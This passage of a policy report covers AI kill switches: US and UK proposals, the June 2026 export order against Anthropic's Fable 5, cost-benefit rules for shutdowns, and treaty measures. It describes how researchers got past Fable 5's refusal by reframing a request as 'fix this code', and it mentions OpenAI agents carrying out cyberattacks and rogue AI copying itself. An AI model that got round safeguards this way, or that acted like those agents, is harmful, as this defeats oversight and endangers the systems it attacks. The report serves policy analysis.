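Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill by Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, among recent proposals for AI kill switches. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, focuses instead on transparency, audits and incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act could still affect shutdown, because as introduced it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. Shutdown orders are not among them, so California might keep a power to issue such orders but lose the independent audits and 48-hour reports it would use to decide when to issue one. Trahan published a revised outline on November 19 that would let states keep stricter rules, but no new bill text has followed, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu would also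 reject a law that stopped states from going further than the federal government.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party will control both chambers. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Giella adds that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties, so Trump might have to reconsider. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which Democrats could not reach without many Republicans.

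California legislators could propose new bills from December 7. Xavier Becerra, who was elected to succeed Newsom, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". The state has meanwhile sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. A lawsuit can make a company pay for what its agents did, but only after they have done it.

### What developers say they would accept

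Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI now supports mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, as well as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This is a considerable change from 2024, when the company opposed SB 1047, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would let anyone order it to shut down a model. Lehane does not endorse the AI Kill Switch Act or any other particular federal bill.

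OpenAI's proposal is clearer than the Kill Switch Act on reporting. Lehane wants companies to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models have breached, including "during development or evaluation". That would plainly cover the Hugging Face incident. But the notice would go to the victim, and OpenAI is still working out which incidents it thinks companies should report to the federal government.

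In a statement from its chief global affairs officer, Anthropic welcomed California's report for advancing the discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. Welcoming the report does not amount to supporting a state power to shut down Anthropic's models.

On September 2, OpenAI told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. Congress had sent the company 23 questions about the July incident, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI answered only some of them and did not provide the agents' logs. Casar called the refusal deeply concerning. DHS could have subpoenaed the logs under H.R. 9917.

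## Who should decide on a shutdown, and what does a mistake cost?

In June 2026 no American law gave officials a specific power to shut down AI models, but the government still made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations for cyber defence. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both.

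### The order of June 12

Amazon, both a major investor in Anthropic and a competitor, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called the administration.

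The two sides disagree about what happened next. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, as Fortune (2026) reported.

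Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The government managed this without special hardware or a switch of its own. Anthropic's staff took the models down, although the company thought the order was a mistake. Anyone who tried to use Fable 5 could see that it was gone. But the order covered only foreign nationals, so it did not stop American employees from running the models inside the company.

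### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department regularly sends such letters to block chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

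Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, when his order covered foreign nationals from every country. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. It is much less clear that a model's answer to a foreigner's question counts. A Fable user never receives the model's weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could argue that a foreign laboratory might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules for this kind of export exempt finished software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes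 recover its source code.

Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

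Anthropic obeyed the government's order within hours, before any court could decide whether it had to. Legion, an AI startup that had built its legal software on Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor flaws, all already known.

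Anthropic gave the research paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to look for security issues in open-source code with known flaws and in new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders need to do this every day, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence.

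Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

The government had a better argument than this particular jailbreak. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so the public's safety depended on safeguards that researchers had partly bypassed within days. Anthropic wrote that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

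Officials were also worried about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had pressed for emergency controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of users, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. This concern may explain why the order covered Mythos 5 even though the public could not use it.

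On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but Moussouris reached a similar view, and dozens of other security experts signed a letter against the order. The government may have had secret evidence of a larger danger, but it has not published any.

### What the stop cost and how it ended

Anthropic said it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. Cyber defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the NSA was among those affected. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the loss held back American allies' cyber capabilities. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees,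 and Rozenshtein warned that such controls might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

On June 26 the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless requests more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were hardly a reason for an emergency stop.

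Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, without setting criteria or promising notice, a hearing or an appeal.

No public standard had governed the original order either. Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and who could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act a month later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress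 in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

### When is a stop worth its cost?

A simple rule helps to separate the parts of this dispute. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *H* the harm that a stop would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping. A stop is worthwhile when

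*pH* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose that stopping a model costs $200 million and would avert $10 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. Society does better by stopping it whenever the chance of danger is above 2% (200 ÷ 10,000), even if most such alarms are false.

Now suppose the developer would bear the whole cost of stopping but only a tenth of the harm, because the rest would fall on strangers. Stopping would cost it $200 million and its share of the harm would be $1 billion, so its threshold for stopping is a 20% chance of danger. At a 10% chance, the total expected harm is $1 billion, five times the cost of stopping. The developer's share is only $100 million, so it loses less on average by carrying on. A company can therefore stop too late even if it estimates the danger honestly.

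Customers also bear some of the cost of a shutdown. If they bear half, the developer's threshold falls to 10%, which is still five times too high. The threshold is right only when the developer bears the same share of the harm as of the cost. Making developers pay for damage would bring those shares closer together, while pressure from competitors widens the gap by making it more expensive for developers to stop.

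Officials have distorted incentives too. If the public would blame an official for a cyberattack but hardly notice the losses of firms that depend on a model, the official may count only a tenth of the cost. The threshold is then $20 million ÷ $10 billion, or 0.2%, and the official stops models far too readily. But officials may wait too long if they fear a lawsuit or a fall in the stock market, or if they expect the harm to come after they leave office.

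*H* includes only harm that the stop would prevent. If attackers could do 95% of the same damage with other models, stopping this one would avert only $500 million, and the threshold would rise to 40%. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests that officials might use. Under an incremental-risk test, they would restrict a model only if it gave attackers something substantially new. Under a capability-based test, any sensitive ability would be enough, even if other models had it too.

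Anthropic defended Fable 5 with an incremental-risk argument. Hoefer expects officials to gradually adopt the capability-based test because it is easier to apply, since they would not need to know what every other model in the world can do. He also gives a serious reason for using it, which is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that the ability is new may act too late.

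The rule works badly for extreme dangers. If the estimated harm is $1 trillion, a shutdown that costs $200 million is worthwhile once the chance of that harm exceeds one in 5,000, and nobody can estimate such small chances reliably. Anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe could use the rule to justify stopping almost anything. A law therefore needs a standard of evidence as well as a comparison of costs.

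A short stop needs less evidence. Suppose the $200 million is spread evenly over 18 days, so that three days cost about $33 million. Officials stop the model for three days while experts investigate, and the experts always reach the right answer. A false alarm then costs $33 million. If the danger is real, the stop continues, costs the full $200 million and averts $10 billion, a gain of $9.8 billion. In millions of dollars, stopping is worthwhile when

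*p* × 9,800 > (1 − *p*) × 33,

or when *p* is above about 0.34%. That is one sixth of the original threshold. The calculation assumes that without the stop the harm would happen before the experts finished. If it would take weeks, they could investigate with the model still running.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a similar process, in which a new agency would have 72 hours to review an urgent threat and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish written findings within 30 days, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The agency could also choose a milder remedy. For a narrow jailbreak like the one in Fable 5, it might require only a repair and closer monitoring.

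### Was the order political?

Many people suspected that the June order had little to do with security. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In response, the administration declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American business, and told federal agencies to stop using its products.

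Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company in court. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." She ruled in August that the blacklisting violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

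That ruling concerned the Pentagon's actions, not the export order, but it makes the suspicion about June more reasonable. The administration restricted only Anthropic, although other companies' models could reproduce what the jailbreak had produced. Rozenshtein reports that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some restrictions on exporting models may be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, 2026).

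There is also evidence against a political motive. The first warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the model's cyber abilities were real, and the government lifted the controls in under three weeks without making the company accept the Pentagon's terms. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The evidence is inconclusive. If Lutnick had been required to publish his reasons and apply the same test to every developer, outsiders could have judged the order on its merits.

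Even an order that ends quickly can give officials lasting influence. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June after talking to officials. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plan to sell shares. A government with that much influence over a company could ask for favours unrelated to safety.

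### Who could make the decision

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what, and when. The table compares five possible decision-makers.

| Decider | Speed | Knowledge | Independence | How somebody could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes to hours | Best on its own models | Low, because stopping costs it money | By hiding a danger or playing it down |
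| Government regulator | Hours, if it has the power | Depends on its staff and on what developers disclose | Independent of the company but not of politicians | By punishing critics or favouring rivals |
| Court | Usually weeks or months | Mostly what the two sides present | High | By using appeals to delay a stop |
| Independent panel | Three days for an urgent review, in Rasser's proposal | Good on models it has already tested | High, if members have fixed terms and secure funding | By placing industry or political allies on it |
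| Several parties jointly | As fast as the last vote needed | Combines what the members know | Depends on who holds the votes | By blocking a justified stop |

The developer has to be able to stop its own system, since it can usually act fastest. A June memorandum from President Trump could make that harder. It directs national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel rely on for missions, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The government has a good reason for this, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a country's defences during a war. But a developer that found a serious fault in such a system might have to persuade officials to let it shut the system down.

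A regulator can overrule a developer that waits too long, if it understands the evidence. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations, so the expertise exists on a small scale. But the Commerce Secretary can fire CAISI's leaders at any time, which makes it hard for them to contradict the department.

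Courts are better at correcting a decision than at making one in an emergency. A judge blocked parts of the Pentagon's blacklisting in March, within about a month. In April an appeals court refused to suspend the supply-chain label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs in wartime. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the first designation, and a small firm like Legion could go bankrupt waiting that long.

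Amodei proposed a different arrangement in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, two days before the June order. He compares powerful models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. A government agency or licensed private evaluators would test the models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only if these tests showed it to be unacceptably dangerous, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Amodei has an obvious interest in the rules, but officials could use the power he proposed against his own company. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process.

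Rasser's agency would be better protected from politics than CAISI is. Its leaders would serve staggered fixed terms, Congress would fund it so it did not depend on developers' fees, and courts could review its orders. Conflict-of-interest rules would limit movement between the agency and the companies it reviews. Rasser argues that industry influence over such a body would still be less of a problem than a system in which a chief executive can phone a cabinet secretary about a competitor's product.

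Rasser considers the 72-hour review feasible because the agency would already have tested the model before release. But OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the agency might have had to start its testing from scratch. Three days is also a long time for agents that work as fast as OpenAI's did in July.

Requiring several parties to agree makes a stop harder to abuse, but it can also make a necessary stop harder to get. Suppose a panel has five members who judge independently, and each votes to stop the model in 10% of false alarms and 80% of real emergencies.

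| Votes needed to stop | Chance of a stop in a false alarm | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 99.97% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of five votes works well here. But if each member recognised only 40% of real emergencies, the same rule would stop just 32% of them. The panel also loses most of its advantage if every member relies on the same information. Five officials who had read only Amazon's report might all have made the same mistake.

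The length of a stop could determine how many people have to agree to it. One official could order a stop of up to three days, but anything longer would need approval from a majority of an independent panel whose members the official could not dismiss. The company could appeal to a court. The law would also have to prevent the official from ordering one short stop after another. Under these rules, Lutnick could still have acted on June 12, but by June 15 he would have needed the panel's approval to continue the stop.

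### The case against any government switch

Some critics think no official should have this power, however carefully Congress limits it. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article by lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without solving the problem of rogue AI. It favors rigorous testing, secure design and systems that can withstand failures instead.

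Another opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, raises much the same security objection as Nvidia did to switches in chips, but about the AI agents that banks, power grids and water systems are coming to depend on. It also objects that the bill would give officials too much discretion over what counts as a dangerous risk, and that foreign governments would avoid American agents that Washington could turn off.

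As with chips, the security risk depends on the design. Requiring a company to maintain the ability that Anthropic used in June adds little risk if only its own staff can use it. A remote switch that officials could operate would be much more dangerous, and the June order showed that the government does not need one when a company is willing to obey.

The objection about foreign customers is stronger, but refusing to pass a kill-switch law would not resolve it, because officials cut off America's allies in June without such a law. A law with clear limits might reassure foreign buyers more than no law would, although those buyers would still depend on American officials to respect the limits.

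CyberScoop's article also recommends clear liability rules, which would make developers pay for more of the harm they cause and so lower the threshold at which they shut a system down. But a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its assets, and it may be unclear who caused an attack until it is over. Better testing and security would reduce the number of emergencies, but someone would still have to decide what to do in the rest.

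### Keeping services running

A dangerous model becomes harder to stop as more people depend on it. If a hospital uses a model to check drug doses, turning it off suddenly could injure patients, and an official who knows this may hesitate even when the model poses a serious danger. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown.

Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to prepare a replacement for each important use, much as hospitals must have backup power. The replacement would usually be an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust. Suppose a bank uses a new model to watch for cyberattacks, and the developer discovers that copies of the model may be helping attackers. The developer would send the bank's requests to the older model, with instructions adapted and tested in advance, and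 the bank would call in human experts to cover what the older model might miss. The bank could return to the new model once engineers had fixed the problem.

In the earlier example, if the older model preserved 70% of the value that customers would otherwise lose, the cost of a stop would fall from $200 million to $60 million, and the threshold for stopping would fall from 2% to 0.6%. If the fallback cost $20 million a year to maintain, it would pay for itself if there were at least one such stop every seven years.

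Anthropic already does this on a small scale. When its filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the company sends the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Its other models also stayed online throughout the June order, so many customers had an alternative. Legion's complaint suggests these alternatives were not enough for every business. Some products may need abilities that only the newest model has, and others may need weeks of testing before a replacement works properly.

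Contracts often don't cover this situation either. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that 18 days is longer than the brief outages providers normally credit customers for, but may be too short to let a customer end the contract. They suggest that contracts state how quickly a provider must move customers to another model and who pays if the government forces a withdrawal. Firms can also arrange access to a second developer's model, which would help if an order or a security breach affected everything the first developer offers.

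A fallback has to take over as quickly as the service requires. An office can wait a few hours for another model to draft its letters, but a system that controls machinery may need a replacement within seconds, already loaded on separate chips. Some services, such as those that handle drug doses, should fall back to people or ordinary software because a weaker model may make too many mistakes. Developers would also need to check that the older model does not have the same fault as the new one. If the same jailbreak works on both, switching models would make the service worse for customers while barely limiting attackers. Anthropic found such an overlap in June, when its tests showed that Opus 4.8 could reproduce everything in the report that had led the government to order Fable 5 offline.

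## Can a shutdown hold beyond one company and one country?

While Fable 5 was offline in June, anyone could have used another company's model to find the flaws it had found. Shutting down an AI system ends the danger only if nobody else can provide the same ability. But somebody may be running a copy of the weights, the developer may have published them, or a rival may have built a model that is just as capable.

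### Copies, open weights and rivals

Weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. A thief could run the model on about sixteen H100 chips. Turning off every server the developer owns would not affect this copy, and the developer might never learn that it exists.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal them. The developer can withdraw the download, and a government can order cloud companies to stop hosting the model. Most users would then lose access, since few people own enough chips to run a large model. But suppose 1,000 organisations have downloaded the weights, and each has an independent 99% chance of deleting them when told to. On average, ten copies would survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of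 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the most capable models on average. That estimate is now a year old, and the lag behind models that developers have not released is longer. Still, a lag of months limits what a shutdown can achieve. If an ability appears in an open-weight model three months after a leading developer first has it, and officials take one month to shut the leading model down, the shutdown keeps the ability out of use for at most two months. That can still be valuable if defenders use the time to repair the flaws that such a model could find.

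A rival's model may be even closer. If the rival is abroad, the government that ordered the stop cannot enforce it there. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would give American officials no power over servers in China.

### Britain's "last-resort powers"

A country that hosts few of the leading models has less to switch off, but the Labour MP Alex Sobel still proposed a British kill switch. His addition to the government's bill, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), would give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a breach of important computer networks and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

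The amendment prepares for an emergency more thoroughly than the American bill does. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, provide a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. If an operator refused, officials could close the premises and turn off the systems, so the shutdown would not depend on anyone's good faith. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. After officials stepped in, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

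The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026).

On September 11, the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). That is true of a model running in Virginia, which a British minister can't reach. But it is a weak answer to Sobel's amendment, which was about data centres, because officials can turn off a data centre in Britain. The amendment would have helped Britain stop a system running on British machines, though it would have been nearly useless against one attacking from abroad.

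Sobel had already conceded in PoliticsHome in July that a separate bill to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might not by itself produce an international agreement. He argued that it would still force the government to face the threat. On the day the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support that bill and seek a global treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers. The government also opposed the superintelligence bill.

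In October, however, the British government proposed new powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion article, describes a clause that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. A foreign developer could come under the law if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

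On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and that no country could pass such a law alone. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*), which is hard to reconcile with the October clause. Officials reportedly fear that Britain's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

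As a rough guide to the risk, Smith cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. If British rules had the same effect as European ones, Britain would lose or wait for about four more releases in every hundred. That would be a real but modest loss, and a power that ministers could use only in a catastrophe might have a smaller effect. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagrees with Reynolds and says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

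Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that Britain's reliance on foreign technology gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the June order supports his claim, since it cut off America's allies along with everyone else.

Burnham now wants the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency Britain takes over next year, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The first of its four principles is that AI should do what people want, and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in" (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The announcement leaves open who would step in and how they could stop a system in another country.

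### What an enforced halt would need

If several countries halted together, a developer could not escape the rules by moving between them. Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out what this would take in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Authorities might need to restrict the training of new models, the further training of finished ones, and inference. If a dangerous model already exists, stopping new training comes too late, so they have to concentrate on inference.

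The paper lists 35 measures and grades how ready the technology for each is. Fifteen score high, meaning no technical hurdle remains. Twelve score medium, meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice, and eight score low, meaning there is no working prototype.

| What authorities would control | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting and monitoring data centres | Moving chips into a few declared data centres | Chips that prove their own location |
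| Manufacture | Spotting new chip factories; confirming that one has closed | Restricting equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Use of chips | Limits on training compute; controls at the data centre | Limits on capability; choosing which data centres to monitor; chips that can only run models | Controls in chips or software; limits on home computers |
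| Developers | Mandatory reports; outside tests; whistleblowers; espionage | Safety inspections; auditors inside companies | AI systems as auditors |
| Spread of models | Limiting who can use a model; limiting open-weight releases | Protecting weights and research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware or resist further training |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; telling AI models not to help with AI research | Defining banned research; monitoring researchers' work | None |

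The grades are preliminary estimates from 2025, and some may be out of date. For example, Nvidia has since announced software that could indicate which country a chip is in. The grades also don't account for politics. A government would have to agree to close a chip factory before satellites and electricity data could confirm the closure.

Controls at data centres score high because the chips are in a known building where inspectors can see the electricity and network connections. Controls inside chips score low because, as with the off-switches described earlier, someone still has to build them and make them hard for an owner to remove. A halt that began soon would therefore rely mostly on inspections and controls at data centres.

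A shutdown would be much easier to enforce on concentrated compute than on scattered compute. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is hard to hide from anyone watching the electricity grid. Divided into groups of 16, the same chips would occupy 6,250 sites, each using about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as a restaurant kitchen. Inspectors making 500 visits a year could check the large data centre almost daily, but they would need twelve and a half years to visit every small site once, even if they knew all the addresses.

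Scattering chips across distant sites also slows down a cheater's training, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, and ordinary connections between sites slow that exchange. Copies of a finished model can run without this slowdown because each group of chips can work alone. Controlling large data centres is therefore more effective at preventing the next dangerous model than at stopping copies of an existing one.

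### Algorithms that need less compute

Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on chips, because they let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times as much computing power as a secret project could assemble. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, the project can train the model after

ln(100) ÷ ln(*a*) years.

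If efficiency triples every year, the limit on chips holds for about 4.2 years. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, the limit would hold for about 11.4 years. This is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes research. Research is the hardest item on its list to police because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, without any chips for inspectors to count.

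### Treaties, moratoriums and threats

A halt could start before an emergency or after one. In the plan that Barnett, Scher and Abecassis call "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. They deal with the emergency, then monitor compute worldwide, either turning chips off or allowing only work that inspectors can verify. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would start earlier, with national licensing of large training runs and a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades.

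In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a more detailed draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility would take about five years to reach the banned amount.

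The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would track chips and verify what their owners use them for, and if a country defected, the others could take escalating measures to stop it. People could keep using safe existing AI applications. The researchers thought these rules would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they acknowledged that further progress in AI could weaken them and that governments lacked the political will. Since then, OpenAI has released a model that meets the company's own Critical threshold, so a treaty signed now would have to deal with existing models as well as future ones.

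Governments could avoid much of the inspection by halting the production of new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories can make the most advanced ones, and they are large, expensive and fragile, so rival countries could each check independently that production had stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that such a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips, but only if it began early enough. The paper cites a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, in which case a two-year delay would leave ten times as much in use when the moratorium began. The claim about decades looks optimistic if algorithms keep improving quickly, as the calculation above suggests.

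A less drastic option is a pause button for compute. Governments would set up the tracking and controls now but leave them unused until they agreed on a reason to act. This is close to the "off-switch" that Malo Bourgon described to Canadian legislators. Chip owners could carry on as before until then, but they would have to trust governments not to use the controls for some other purpose.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), proposes deterrence instead of a shared control system. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that was about to produce a destabilising AI system, an arrangement the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Export controls and better security for model weights would keep the technology from criminals and terrorists.

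In the game between developers described earlier, the threat of sabotage makes the penalty for continuing very large. But it does little to improve detection, and may make it worse, because a state that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to bury them or spread them out. A government that destroys a data centre because its intelligence agencies were wrong may also start a war, whereas an inspector who suspects a training run can ask to see the records. A pause button carries less risk of war, but it works only if rival governments agree beforehand to install it.

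### Stopping a system that has already spread

A treaty against new training would not stop an AI system that was already copying itself around the world. Michael Vermeer of RAND tells Hall that a worldwide stop would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Existing security tools can isolate a system if defenders know where it is running. Vermeer has also explored a much more speculative option, "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down a rogue system and disrupt it, but defenders would have to be able to control those agents. Cutting off the internet everywhere would disrupt hospitals, banks and the defenders' own communications, and it would not stop copies already running.

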